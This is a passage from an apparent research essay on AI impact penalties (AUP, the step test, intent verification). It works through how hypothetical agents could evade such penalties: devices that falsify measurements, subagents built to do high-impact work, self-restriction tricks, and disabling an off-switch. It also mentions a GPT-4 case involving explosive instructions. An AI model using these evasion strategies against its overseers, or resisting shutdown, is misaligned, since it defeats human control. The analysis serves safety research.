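$$V(h_0)-u_A=L(a_1)+L(a_2)+\cdots+L(a_n),$$

where $h_0$ is the history at the start and $u_A$ is the value the plan actually achieves. If the plan falls short, at least one action must have a positive loss, as Armstrong claimed. But an action passes the step test if $L(a)<L(\varnothing)$, so a loss is acceptable as long as idling would lose more. This is Turner's point.

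Finer division affects some losses more than others. Suppose an agent has five steps left and two machines. The fast one adds 0.2 to the goal per step, and the quiet one adds 0.16. Running the quiet machine for one step loses 0.04 compared with the fast one, while idling loses 0.2, so the quiet machine passes. If we divide each step into a hundred parts, the losses become 0.0004 and 0.002, and the quiet machine still passes.

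Now suppose the agent can use only one machine per epoch and must select it with a single command. Selecting the quiet machine takes one tiny step but loses about 0.2, because the agent gives up the fast machine for good. Idling for that step loses only 0.002, so selecting the quiet machine fails the check. If the agent could choose "run the quiet machine for the whole epoch" as one coarse action, that action would pass, because the comparison would be 0.8 against 0.

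Dividing actions finely therefore lets an agent hold back a little at every step, but not commit itself to holding back. Armstrong's confirmation is such a commitment, and so are many ordinary decisions, such as buying the smaller of two machines. If designers chose coarser actions to permit these commitments, they would also let through actions that both help the goal and evade the penalty.

### Asking why the agent chose an action

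A test of motive would check whether the agent chose an action to keep its penalty low, rather than how much the action contributes to the main goal. This would require a definition of intention that applies to machines.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition of intent. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been certain to cause the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the insurance money were coming anyway, Bob would leave the garage alone, so he intended to collect the money. He would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so the loss of the car is a side effect.

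The definition also covers the means to an end. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that fetches coffee by acquiring beans, operating an espresso machine and resisting attempts to switch it off. The robot intends each of these steps, because it could leave that step out of its plan if the step were certain to happen anyway. Carey (2024) makes a related distinction in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*. An agent has an instrumental control incentive if it can increase its expected utility by influencing some part of the world, while an impact incentive also includes influence that is only a side effect.

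The formal definition uses a causal model, which specifies how each variable depends on others and on the agent's decision. Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, $\hat\pi$ an alternative from a reference set of policies it could have followed, and $U$ its total utility. Leaving out one refinement, the main condition for intending the outcomes of a set of variables $Y$ is

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[U]\le\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}\bigl[U_{Y=Y_\pi}\bigr].$$

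On the right, the agent follows the alternative policy, but the variables in $Y$ keep the values they would have had under $\pi$. No smaller set of variables may satisfy the condition, which excludes irrelevant side effects. The refinement allows $Y$ to be fixed only in certain circumstances. Suppose a spy sends signals to lure submarines into a minefield, and one submarine never receives the signal but wanders in by chance. The spy did not intentionally cause that submarine to enter, because it would have done so whatever the spy did.

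### Motive and the impact penalty

Ward and colleagues did not apply their definition to impact penalties, so this argument goes beyond their paper. The test is whether the agent would still choose an action if its penalty were going to be low anyway.

Let $P(a)$ be the total scaled penalty the agent expects if it takes action $a$, and suppose it prefers $a$ to an alternative $b$. If we fix the penalty at $P(a)$ for both, the condition becomes

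$$Q^{\text{epoch}}_{u_A}(ha)-P(a)\le Q^{\text{epoch}}_{u_A}(hb)-P(a).$$

The penalties cancel, leaving $Q^{\text{epoch}}_{u_A}(ha)\le Q^{\text{epoch}}_{u_A}(hb)$. If $b$ is the null action, this is exactly the condition for failing the step test. If $b$ is the best action for the main goal, it is the condition for failing the greedy version, except that it also includes ties. So Turner's two checks are already simple tests of motive that compare $a$ with different alternatives.

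The greedy version allows an agent with a step to spare to install a device that does nothing for its goal. The motive test's treatment of ties rules this out, because the agent prefers the device to an equally useful action only for its lower penalty. Unfortunately, the same rule rejects an agent's choice of a route that leaves a vase intact over an equally good route that breaks it, which is exactly the kind of choice an impact penalty is meant to encourage.

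The same problem arises when the gentler choice has a drawback. The table compares three plans for the five remaining steps. The device, from the original paperclip example, takes a step to install and hides all later impact. "Actual impact" is what the penalty would be if nothing interfered with the measurement.

| Plan | Main goal | Actual impact | Measured penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
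| Fast machine | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fast machine with the device | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Quiet machine | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

If the measured penalty were 0.1 whatever the agent did, the agent would run the fast machine without the device and score 0.9. So it chooses the device to lower its penalty, and the quiet machine for the same reason. The two plans have the same goal value, penalty and score, so no test that uses only those numbers could tell them apart.

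The step test separates running the quiet machine from installing the device when the agent can switch machines freely, because running the quiet machine for a step beats idling and installing the device does not. It no longer separates them when the agent combines the device with useful work, or when the quiet machine requires a commitment. The next table gives the results for four actions. In the motive test, the alternative is the best action for the main goal.

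| Action | Does more for the goal than idling? | Chosen for its lower penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Run the quiet machine for a step | Yes | Yes |
| Make a paperclip and install the device, as one action | Yes | Yes |
| Commit to the quiet machine for the whole epoch | No | Yes |
| Install the device | No | Yes |

The first and third actions are honest, and the second and fourth are evasive. Asking both questions still does not distinguish an honest action from the evasive one below it. If the agent could take over the local factories, it would run even the fast machine only to keep its penalty low.

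Causal models suggest a way to separate them. The quiet machine lowers the penalty by lowering the actual impact, whereas the device lowers only the measurement. If we fix actual impact at 0.1, the fast machine becomes the better choice, so the agent must have chosen the quiet machine to reduce its actual impact. If we fix actual impact at 0.5, the fast machine still scores 0.7 with the device and 0.5 without it, so reducing actual impact was not the agent's reason for installing the device. A rule could permit an agent to lower its penalty only by lowering its actual impact. But the designers would first need a variable that represented actual impact correctly, and if they had one, they could base the penalty on it directly.

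### When an action has several reasons

An agent may have more than one reason for an action. Ward and colleagues give the example of Alice, who donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 6 to her and the donation costs 10, for a net gain of 8. If she were certain to get one benefit anyway, not donating would be worth only 6, so she would still donate. If she were certain to get two, not donating would be worth 12, so she would keep her money. The definition therefore lets a group of outcomes count as intended together. Alice also ends up on the charity's mailing list, which is a side effect because it is not part of her reason for donating.

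This refinement matters when an agent has a good reason to take an action and also wants to lower its penalty. Suppose one machine gives a goal value of 0.8 with a penalty of 0.1, for a score of 0.7, while a worse one gives 0.5 with a penalty of 0.3, for a score of 0.2. If we changed only the worse machine's penalty to match the better one's, it would score 0.4. If we changed only its goal value, it would score 0.5. The scores become equal only when we change both, so under the refined definition the agent intends both outcomes. Designers can therefore use the definition to detect a wish to lower the penalty even when the action also serves the goal better. But they would detect the same wish in any agent that chose an efficient machine over a wasteful one, so they could not simply forbid every action with this motive.

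Neither version catches the sealed machine once the agent's wire has run out. The agent's only alternative is then to do nothing, which has no penalty. The agent starts the machine because it wants one more paperclip, and the false picture only makes the paperclip worth the penalty. Designers could instead ask whether the agent would still start the machine if the false picture failed. It would not if the full penalty for cutting off the telephones was more than 0.01. But an honest agent would also abandon the quiet machine if it turned out to be as disruptive as the fast one, because its score would fall from 0.7 to 0.3.

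### Inferring motive from behaviour

If an agent plans with an explicit formula, its designers can check its motive directly by holding the penalty fixed and running the calculation again. Many trained systems have no such formula, so Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural definition of intent, based on whether the agent changes its policy when an outcome is made certain. They prove that this matches the original definition if the agent finds an optimal policy after every possible change to its environment and changes policy only when it strictly gains by doing so.

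Ward and colleagues apply the idea to agents that play CoinRun, a video game where the player has to reach a coin. Researchers had earlier trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent kept running to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course. Ward and colleagues note that a full test would have to check every minimal set of outcomes, which is infeasible in practice.

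Habits like the first agent's would also be a problem for a test of penalty evasion. Suppose training rewarded an agent for installing a device that lowered its penalty, until the agent installed one in every new environment. If the designers then held the penalty constant, the agent might install the device anyway. The behavioural test would find no intention to lower the penalty, even though the device would still lower it whenever it was not held constant.

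The paper's demonstrations with GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, show another difficulty. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, the model recommended aspirin. By the behavioural definition, this change is evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help. But GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused the same request when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, this change means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

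Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. The model may not have recognized that the instructions were for C-4 until the user named it, or the remark may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In either case, the remark would have done more than make an outcome certain. Telling an agent that its penalty will be low whatever it does could have similar side effects, such as making the agent suspect a test.

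The definition is also limited to a single decision, which can be the choice of an entire policy. Ward and colleagues leave extending it to several decisions for future work. Checking individual actions would require that extension, because an agent might have a good reason for its plan as a whole but include one step only to lower its penalty.

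## Building a second agent that the penalty does not count

An agent could also build a second agent, or subagent, to do the impactful work. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner did not expect this to help, because his penalty does not depend on who is to blame for a change. He thought that creating a high-impact successor would be about as impactful as being one. In 2020 Armstrong, whose 2018 construction also relied on a second agent, argued in a series of posts that this is often false.

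### The corridor and the teleporters

In Armstrong's first example, a robot stands in a very long corridor and has to get a blue button pressed. The main goal is worth 1 if any robot presses the button at once, and each turn of delay multiplies that value by a discount factor $\gamma$. The top wall has an alcove every three squares, and each alcove contains a glowing square. A robot that reaches a glowing square can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful.

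The designers want to prevent that, so they add an impact penalty with one auxiliary goal, worth $\Omega$ if the robot ever stands on a certain red button. No path leads to the red button, so the robot can reach it only by teleporting. If the nearest teleporter is $k$ moves away, the robot needs $k$ turns to get there and one more to teleport, so the attainable utility of the auxiliary goal is

$$\Omega\,\gamma^{k+1}.$$

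The penalty for an action is the difference between this value after the action and after one idle turn. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the robot is two moves from a teleporter. Moving closer gives $0.729\,\Omega$ and idling gives $0.656\,\Omega$, so the penalty is $0.073\,\Omega$. Moving one move farther away gives $0.590\,\Omega$, for a penalty of $0.066\,\Omega$. If $\Omega$ is 100, either penalty is far more than the main goal is worth.

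The robot therefore has to stay exactly two moves from a teleporter. The alcoves are alternately one and two squares deep, so it can do this by zigzagging down the corridor. It reaches the blue button without incurring a penalty or becoming powerful, which is what the designers wanted.

Now suppose the robot can build a subagent from parts beside it. The robot stays two moves from a teleporter while it builds, so the penalty is still zero. When the subagent is finished, the robot idles forever. Its penalty then compares idling with idling, so the penalty is zero whatever the subagent does. The subagent walks to a teleporter in two turns and teleports to the blue button in the third.

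If the robot needs 30 turns to walk to the button itself and 5 turns to build the subagent, the subagent presses the button on turn 8. The main goal is then worth about 0.43, compared with 0.04 if the robot walks. The robot gains from building the subagent whenever that takes over three turns less than walking.

### Why the penalty misses the subagent

The penalty depends on what the first robot could achieve if it pursued the red button from now on, not on what the subagent could achieve. A powerful subagent might still change the first robot's ability to pursue the button, but Armstrong showed how the robot could program the subagent to avoid this.

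Suppose the robot can build the subagent in a single action, $a_{\text{sub}}$, and the subagent can see which goal the robot is pursuing. The robot gives it a special rule for its first turn. If the robot has started to pursue an auxiliary goal, the subagent takes itself apart. Otherwise it does whatever best serves the main goal. To calculate the penalty, the robot imagines pursuing an auxiliary goal $R$, and in that imagined future the subagent immediately disappears. So

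$$Q_R(s,a_{\text{sub}})=Q_R(s,\varnothing),$$

where $s$ is the current state of the world, and building the subagent has no penalty. In reality the robot idles and the subagent carries on.

This works only if the robot gives up some control over the subagent. If the robot could be sure that the subagent would obey an order to move onto the red button, the penalty would count the subagent's power as the robot's own. Naiff and Goel write in their review that the subagent's actions would then be part of the agent's actions.

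Designers might try to include the subagent's abilities in the penalty. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong objected that they would first have to define "subagent". The robot could build a mindless machine that travels in a straight line, or it could push a boulder. It makes little sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn towards the red button. But a subagent with a fixed program can't turn either, and Armstrong saw no clear difference between the two cases.

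One reader suggested removing the comparison with inaction, so that the penalty would apply to any high attainable utility. The same reader immediately saw that the agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals, because the formula does not distinguish people from subagents.

Later proposals have not settled the definition. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which includes a version of AUP among its five objectives, requires any subagent to obey shutdown commands. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) penalizes creating agents that do not accept correction, but assumes that the designers know which actions create them. As a short-term approximation, it suggests counting any action that trains a neural network on an unsuitable goal as creating such an agent. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*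 (2020) describes proving safety properties for subagent creation as a largely open mathematical problem.

A second agent is easier to define when an agent can create others only through a known command. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classifies failures in current AI agents, includes starting more subagents than the user authorized and giving subagents excessive permissions. A log of these commands could reveal both failures, but it would not show a subagent that the agent built by other means.

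### Limits on gaining power and on losing it

In the corridor example, the penalty compares each action with a single step of inaction. Krakovna pointed out to Armstrong that the subagent problem depends on the baseline (the world that the penalty compares with the actual one) as well as on what the penalty measures. Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* considers the main alternative, a baseline in which the agent has never acted.

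With the one-step baseline, an agent that always idles incurs no penalty. Once it has built a subagent, it can idle while the subagent acts, which defeats even the "twenty billion questions" measure. That measure still works with the never-acted baseline, because it tracks facts about the world and so registers a change whether the agent or the subagent caused it.

Armstrong calls a penalty "indexical" if it depends on what the agent itself could do. For these penalties, the never-acted baseline gives different results for gains and losses of power. He illustrates gains with a second grid world, where the robot starts eight turns from the red button and is penalized only for getting closer. The direct route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the robot has to take a winding corridor of 28 turns. A subagent can take the direct route in 9 turns. There is no penalty even when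 the subagent is next to the red button, because the robot is still eight turns away. Building the subagent is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19 turns.

The penalty still restricts the subagent somewhat. If the direct route crossed the red button, a robot that wanted the button pressed could wait for the subagent to press it. The attainable utility of that auxiliary goal would therefore rise as the subagent approached the button, and so would the penalty. The subagent can have the power to achieve the auxiliary goals but must not achieve them, which is a much weaker restriction than the designers intended.

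A penalty on losing power is harder to avoid. Suppose the red button is 15 turns away and the robot would have to give its legs to the subagent. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a reward of 1 for the red button, the robot's attainable utility would fall from about 0.21 to 0, and it would incur a penalty for the loss. An independent subagent could not make up for this by pressing the red button, because the button gives a reward only once. The robot avoids the penalty if the subagent obeys its orders, but then the two together still have the ability the penalty was meant to preserve.

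Armstrong also gave a general argument. Let $P_A$ be how far the agent could raise an auxiliary goal above its baseline value, given how the subagent would respond, and let $P_{A,S}$ be how far the two could raise it if both tried. Since they could always do at least as well by both trying,

$$P_{A,S}\ge P_A.$$

If the penalty shrinks as power grows, as a penalty on losses does, the penalty for the pair can be no larger than the penalty for the agent alone, so keeping the agent's penalty low also keeps the pair's penalty low. If the penalty grows with power, a low penalty for the agent does not guarantee a low penalty for the pair, and the pair can be very powerful while the agent's own penalty is zero.

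The table summarizes whether a subagent, once built, can neutralize each kind of penalty.

| What the penalty covers | One-step baseline | Never-acted baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in facts about the world | Yes | No |
| The agent's loss of power | Yes | No |
| The agent's gain in power | Yes | Mostly |

AUP penalizes both gains and losses in the ability to achieve the auxiliary goals, so the pair has to keep that ability without using it. Armstrong compared this to someone who keeps little cash but always carries a bank card. He thought the results undermined the purpose of AUP, which is meant to limit an agent's power, more than that of relative reachability, which is meant to preserve the agent's ability to reach many states.

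Turner's 2018 penalty falls between the two columns. It compares each action with one step of inaction, but its long-term part also simulates a stretch of inaction afterwards. A commenter argued that this should catch most subagents. If an auxiliary goal was met when anyone pressed the red button, and the subagent pressed it during the simulated inaction, the penalty would count it. Designers could also add a goal of reaching any state other than the starting one.

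Armstrong replied that simulating inaction has much the same effect as using the never-acted baseline from the moment the subagent exists. The subagent then can't press the red button, but it can still learn to teleport. He also thought the penalty for creating a subagent could be lower than the penalty for honest work, because the agent incurs it only once. The commenter agreed this could happen. For example, a self-driving car on a winding road might be penalized every time it turned the wheel, since doing nothing at that moment would cause a crash.

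At one point Armstrong also proposed a way around the simulated inaction, in which the robot would signal to the subagent that the test was over. But another commenter noticed that the signal would be penalized, because the subagent would act freely in the future that followed the signal and not in the one that followed idling. Armstrong corrected his post.

### Restricting one's own actions

Armstrong concluded that subagents are one particularly clear case of a wider problem. An indexical penalty depends on what the agent could do in the future, so the agent can reduce it by making some of its future actions impossible.

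In another of his grid worlds, a robot can reach a blue button in 8 moves or take a 46-move detour. The short route passes within three squares of a red button to the south, and its penalty adds up to $2p(\gamma^3-\gamma^7)$, where $p$ is the value of the auxiliary goal. The detour never comes that close to the red button but eventually leads far away from it, for a penalty of $2p(\gamma^7-\gamma^{30})$.

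The robot can also block itself from moving south for the next $n$ turns. It then has to wait $n$ turns before it can reach the red button, however close it gets, so walking past adds no penalty. The only penalty is $p(\gamma^7-\gamma^{n+3})$, for the block itself. The table uses $\gamma=0.9$, $p=1$, $n=31$ and a reward of 2 for the blue button.

| Plan | Discounted reward | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
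| Short route | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Detour | 0.02 | 0.87 | −0.86 |
| Block moves south, then take the short route | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

The robot had no need to go south, so the block does not hinder it. The robot takes the same route as before and has the same effect on the world, but its measured power is lower.

Armstrong imagined an extreme case of this, in which an agent builds a shell around itself. The shell acts freely and has promised to obey the agent in circumstances that will never arise, and the agent never gives it an order. The shell is in effect the same agent with fewer restrictions.

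### The step test in the corridor

Armstrong did not apply intent verification to any of these worlds, so the calculations below go beyond his posts. His worlds have no epochs, so the calculations use the highest discounted value of the main goal instead of the value at the end of an epoch.

In the corridor, an agent without a penalty would take the nearest teleporter to the blue button. The table shows its options when it is two moves from a teleporter and far from the button.

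| Next action | Best continuation without a penalty | Main goal | Penalty | Step test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move towards a teleporter | Reach it next turn, then teleport | 0.729 | $0.073\,\Omega$ | Passes |
| Do nothing | Walk to it in two turns, then teleport | 0.656 | 0 | Exempt |
| Work on the subagent | Abandon the work and do the same | 0.656 | 0 | Fails |
| Take an honest zigzag step | Leave the honest route and do the same | 0.656 | 0 | Fails |

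The check stops the robot from building the subagent. Even the last step of building it fails the check, because the finished subagent would need three more turns to press the button, and the robot could do as well by idling once and then going to press it itself.

But walking to the button fails the check for the same reason, except in the last three moves, when walking is as quick as teleporting. A robot that obeys the check never gets that far. The only action that passes is a step towards the teleporter, which the penalty rules out, so the robot stands still forever. The greedy version gives the same result because moving towards the teleporter is the only best action.

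The check can also stop the robot from blocking its own moves south. If blocking takes a turn, the robot reaches the blue button on the ninth turn, the same as if it had idled for a turn, so blocking fails the check. But Armstrong allowed the robot to block itself without using a turn. If it does this while taking a step towards the button, the combined action is worth 0.430 of the reward, compared with 0.387 for idling, and passes the check.

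### When a subagent is the best plan

The check rejects the subagent in the corridor because an unpenalized robot would have no use for one there. In many other situations it would, because a second agent is useful for most tasks and may be faster than the robot or able to fit into smaller spaces.

Suppose the blue button is too far to walk to in a reasonable time, and the robot is heavy and needs eight turns to reach the nearest teleporter. It can build a light subagent in two turns. The subagent can reach a teleporter in another two turns and press the blue button one turn later. The auxiliary goal still requires the robot itself to stand on the red button, and the subagent is too small to carry the robot there.

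| Next action | Main goal | Auxiliary goal | Penalty | Step test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the subagent | 0.590 | $0.349\,\Omega$ | 0 | Passes |
| Do nothing | 0.531 | $0.349\,\Omega$ | 0 | Exempt |
| Move towards a teleporter | 0.531 | $0.387\,\Omega$ | $0.039\,\Omega$ | Fails |
| Walk along the corridor | 0.531 | $0.349\,\Omega$ | 0 | Fails |

Working on the subagent now gets the button pressed on turn 5, while idling first delays the press to turn 6. The second building step also passes, by 0.656 to 0.590. Neither step has a penalty, because building delays the robot's own journey to the red button exactly as much as idling does. The robot then idles, which is always allowed, while the subagent gains the power the designers wanted to prevent. The greedy version also allows building, since it is the best action available.

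Turner had left open whether some bad behaviour could escape both safeguards. Under this penalty, building a subagent does. The step test even rates it above the honest walk, because the test compares both with a future in which the robot builds the subagent one turn later.

The designers could choose a better auxiliary goal, such as having any robot on the red button. A robot pursuing that goal would also want a subagent, so each building step would bring that goal closer and incur a penalty. But Armstrong advised designing the subagent's program first and making it hard to change. If the robot wrote a fixed program for pressing the blue button before building the body around it, the unfinished machine would never help get a robot onto the red button. Every step would still help the main goal and pass the check, and the penalty would again be zero.

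The robot can't use this trick against the main goal, because Turner's idealized penalty tracks that goal too and would register the rise from 0.531 to 0.590. But honest work that passes the step test must also make the main goal more attainable, so a budget large enough for useful work might also allow a few steps of building.

### A subagent that limits itself

In 2018, the commenter who warned that evasive plans could "smuggle in" a little helpfulness also described a subagent that would cooperate with the penalty. The subagent is an ordinary maximizer with no impact penalty of its own, but it can work out that the first agent would not be allowed to create it if it were going to have a large impact. It therefore limits its impact so that it can exist. This makes creating the subagent a useful action with little measured impact, and the evasion happens only once, when the subagent is created.

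The step test would probably allow this. The agent in the earlier example has 100 steps left and could gain control of the local factories in 60, after which it would make 10 paperclips per step. Suppose it can also spend one step creating a self-limiting subagent that makes one paperclip every five steps. An unpenalized agent would create the subagent, then turn to the factories, and end with 409 paperclips. If it idled for one step first, it would end with 399, so creating the subagent passes the test. It also passes the greedy version, because starting on the factories first also leads to 409 at best.

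The subagent might do no harm if it keeps to its limits. But those limits are only as strict as the first agent's penalty requires, so the subagent can cause any harm that the penalty does not count.

Turner offered two tentative replies. First, new agents that share one's goals are useful for almost any purpose, so creating one might carry a large enough penalty that the agent would do better to work alone. Second, the operators' commitment to switch off a misbehaving agent might also make working alone the better choice. Armstrong's later examples weaken the first reply, because an agent can program a subagent to be useless for the auxiliary goals. The threat of being switched off might deter the agent from building a subagent that the operators would notice, but if they noticed too late, switching off the agent would not stop the subagent.

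## A penalty on the agent's ability to reach its own goal

Armstrong's subagents evade the penalty because an agent can get much better at its main goal while getting no better at the auxiliary goals. In 2020 Turner proposed preventing this by dropping the auxiliary goals and penalizing the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own goal, rather than by adding a check.

### A loophole in measuring survival

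Turner started from the simplified penalty of 2019, which uses a reward function $R$ as the main goal. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is survival, with a reward of 1 for each step the agent is switched on and 0 otherwise. Survival is a good proxy for power, since resources and protection help an agent stay on. Turner thought this version would correctly penalize accumulating resources, avoiding shutdown and taking over the world. If the comparison also included a week of waiting after each action, the penalty seemed to him to cover every classic catastrophe without any information about human values.

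But the agent could evade this penalty with a machine like the device that hid the green lamp. Whenever the agent acted as if it were pursuing survival, the machine would keep the agent's survival reward at the level it could have achieved before. The agent could then take over a power grid for its main goal without a penalty.

### Four repairs

Turner's first fix was to make the agent's own reward function the auxiliary goal. An agent seeks power to get more of its own reward, so penalizing its ability to get that reward should remove its reason to seek power. The machine no longer helps, because it would now have to hold the agent back from its main goal.

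Turner argued that the most penalized reward the agent can get cannot exceed the most $R$ it can get, because the penalized reward is $R$ minus something that is never negative. This answers the objection that the agent, which maximizes the penalized reward, might improve its prospects for that reward while its ability to pursue $R$ appeared unchanged.

The other repairs concern what the penalty measures. Let $V(s)$ be the highest total reward, discounted by $\gamma$ per step, that the agent can expect from state $s$. Let $s_a$ be the next state after action $a$, and $s_\varnothing$ the next state after doing nothing. Then

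$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\,V(s_a).$$

A penalty on changes in $Q$ would penalize the agent for earning immediate reward as well as for becoming more able to reach its goal later. Turner therefore removed the immediate reward and compared only the values of $V$ at the next state. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger pointed out that this change is safe only if it is safe for the agent to grab as much reward as possible in a single step.

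The third repair changed the penalty's scale. The old penalty was divided by $Q(s,\varnothing)$, which grows as the agent becomes more powerful, so a powerful agent would receive a smaller penalty for the same gain. Turner thought the penalty should be larger, because an agent might go from 0.5 to 0.9 of its maximum by being more useful to its designers, but going from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably mean taking power away from people. He instead divided by the disadvantage of inaction, $V(s)-Q(s,\varnothing)$, which is how much the agent loses by idling for one step.

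Finally, he penalized only increases. A modest plan often gives up some of the agent's best possible future, and he did not want to discourage that. The result is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\max\bigl(\mathbb E\,V(s_a)-\mathbb E\,V(s_\varnothing),\,0\bigr)}{V(s)-Q(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The agent receives its ordinary reward, minus a penalty if the action leaves it better placed to earn future reward than idling for one step would. The penalty is that improvement divided by the reward the agent would lose by idling, multiplied by the weight $\lambda$. If the agent would lose nothing by idling, the denominator is zero and the agent has to idle.

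### The off-switch test

Turner tried the formula in Correction, the grid world with the off-switch. With the 2019 penalty and a one-step comparison, the agent disabled the switch whenever $\lambda$ was at most 1. It earned 1 and lost about $\lambda$, because its only substantial penalty came from reaching the goal, which ended the level and any further pursuit of the auxiliary goals.

With the new formula, the agent resisted correction only when $\lambda$ was at most 0.125. The formula no longer penalized finishing the level, but it did penalize the steps leading up to it. Eight penalties of 0.125 cancel out a reward of 1, so the threshold is about what one would expect from a route with eight penalized steps.

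This is an improvement, but the agent can't reach the goal in Correction without disabling the switch, so the test can't show whether the penalty allows harmless work. Krakovna suggested a world with three outcomes: the agent puts a strawberry on a plate without taking over, does so while taking over, or does nothing. She wanted to see the agent choose the first, not just switch between the other two as $\lambda$ changed.

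Turner's more impressive results that year came from testing a different version of the penalty in SafeLife, a set of game levels in which an agent builds and removes patterns of living cells and should leave other patterns alone. The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research, reported that preserving the ability to pursue one randomly chosen reward function was enough to avoid side effects in at least some levels. Krakovna did not expect the same success from a penalty based on the agent's own reward, which gives the agent no reason to spare patterns that its goal ignores. Turner agreed that this new version would do badly in SafeLife. He had designed it for very capable agents, for which he considered the pursuit of power the main danger.

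*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks five objectives in strict order of priority. Task reward comes last, after AUP, so no amount of it can make up for resisting a shutdown.

### Opposite demands

The step test and the new penalty examine nearly the same quantity, but they want it to move in opposite directions. With discounted reward in place of the value at the end of an epoch, an action passes the step test if

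$$R(s,a)-R(s,\varnothing)+\gamma\bigl[\mathbb E\,V(s_a)-\mathbb E\,V(s_\varnothing)\bigr]>0.$$

It avoids the 2020 penalty if the expression in square brackets is zero or negative. An action can satisfy both conditions only if $R(s,a)>R(s,\varnothing)$, which means that it must earn more immediate reward than doing nothing. If rewards depend only on the current state, as in many models, no action can do this, and an agent under both rules could never act without a penalty.

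The table applies the two rules to actions from earlier examples, plus one that pays off at once.

| Action | Step test | 2020 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Start gaining control of the factories | Passes | Penalized |
| Start an honest paperclip when a takeover is possible | Fails | Free |
| Start an honest paperclip when no takeover is possible | Passes | Penalized |
| Confirm a modest order and give up a larger one | Fails | Free |
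| Pick up a finished paperclip | Passes | Free |

The second row shows an advantage of the new penalty. The agent can either gain control of the factories in 60 steps and then make 10 paperclips per step, or make one paperclip by hand every five steps. In this calculation, which is not Turner's, each paperclip is worth 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the work has no end date. The best future always begins with a takeover, and a half-made paperclip does not improve it, so working by hand incurs no penalty and earns a total of about 19.6. The takeover earns 547.2 but incurs penalties of about $45.7\lambda$, so the agent prefers working by hand once $\lambda$ exceeds about 11.5.

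If good security makes a takeover impossible, honest work becomes the best plan, and the agent is penalized about $1.01\lambda$ per step for four of the five steps in making each paperclip. It works only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.24. At $\lambda = 12$, the agent makes paperclips when it could take over the factories but stops once security prevents a takeover.

This also affects how designers would set $\lambda$. Turner proposed starting with a large value and lowering it slowly until the agent did something reasonably helpful. He had proved that this avoids catastrophe if the penalty for catastrophic plans is sufficiently larger than for useful ones, for example ten times as large. In the secure factory, the designers would have to lower $\lambda$ below 0.24 to get any paperclips. If security later lapsed, a takeover would still score about 536, and the agent would choose it.

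### Work that takes several steps

Shah found the general reason why ordinary work can be so expensive. When the best action earns no more right away than idling does, its whole advantage over idling lies in the future:

$$V(s)-Q(s,\varnothing)=\gamma\bigl[\mathbb E\,V(s_a)-\mathbb E\,V(s_\varnothing)\bigr].$$

The fraction in Turner's formula is then exactly $1/\gamma$, whether the agent is taking over a country or reaching for a piece of wire. Shah concluded that the penalties for following the best plan forever would add up without limit, but he did not discount them. With discounting, the total is at most $\lambda/[\gamma(1-\gamma)]$. Even so, the penalty for each step of the best plan does not depend on how much power the agent gains.

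He also considered a fixed denominator. In a predictable world where doing nothing changes nothing, and for plans whose actions are never worse than idling, the formula then amounts to a penalty on every state in proportion to $V(s)$, so the agent is penalized more for being in a better position. Shah thought this was closer to satisficing, in which an agent settles for a good enough result, than to a measure of power.

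A reader illustrated the same problem with an agent that has to move its arm towards some wire before it can make a paperclip. Designers could reward the arm movement directly, which is called reward shaping, but they can reward only the steps they already recognize as useful. If the agent invented a new kind of paperclip machine, nobody would know to reward the early stages of building it. Turner accepted much of this criticism and said penalizing an agent for moving towards its objective was "weird".

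Another reader worried that the agent would repeat a small job forever. Suppose it can get a reward of 1 at every step, or spend three steps on a project that gives a reward of 5 at the end. With almost no discounting, three small jobs earn 3 and the project earns $5-2\lambda$, so if $\lambda$ is above 1, the agent never starts the project, even if the project is harmless.

### Which abilities count

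Turner maintained that the formula had a natural idea behind it. He imagined telling a factory manager to make a lot of paperclips this month, but threatening to fire him if he increased production capacity or upgraded the machines. The manager could still plan ahead and deal with problems.

Shah replied that this makes sense only because we already know roughly what "capacity" and "upgrade" mean. He asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make people work longer hours, or switch to a different source of steel to reduce defects. He was also unsure what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner thought these were good questions but did not settle them.

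Krakovna objected that people need to keep their own abilities, and an agent can destroy those without gaining any itself. Suppose an AI in a laboratory earns reward for designing new viruses, and one escapes and causes a pandemic. The formula does not penalize the AI for the pandemic if it does not help with future designs, though it does penalize the AI for reading biology textbooks. The step test would reject a deliberate release that did nothing for the AI's goal, but it would allow the AI to skip a safety procedure if that helped it finish the next design sooner.

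### A subagent finished on schedule

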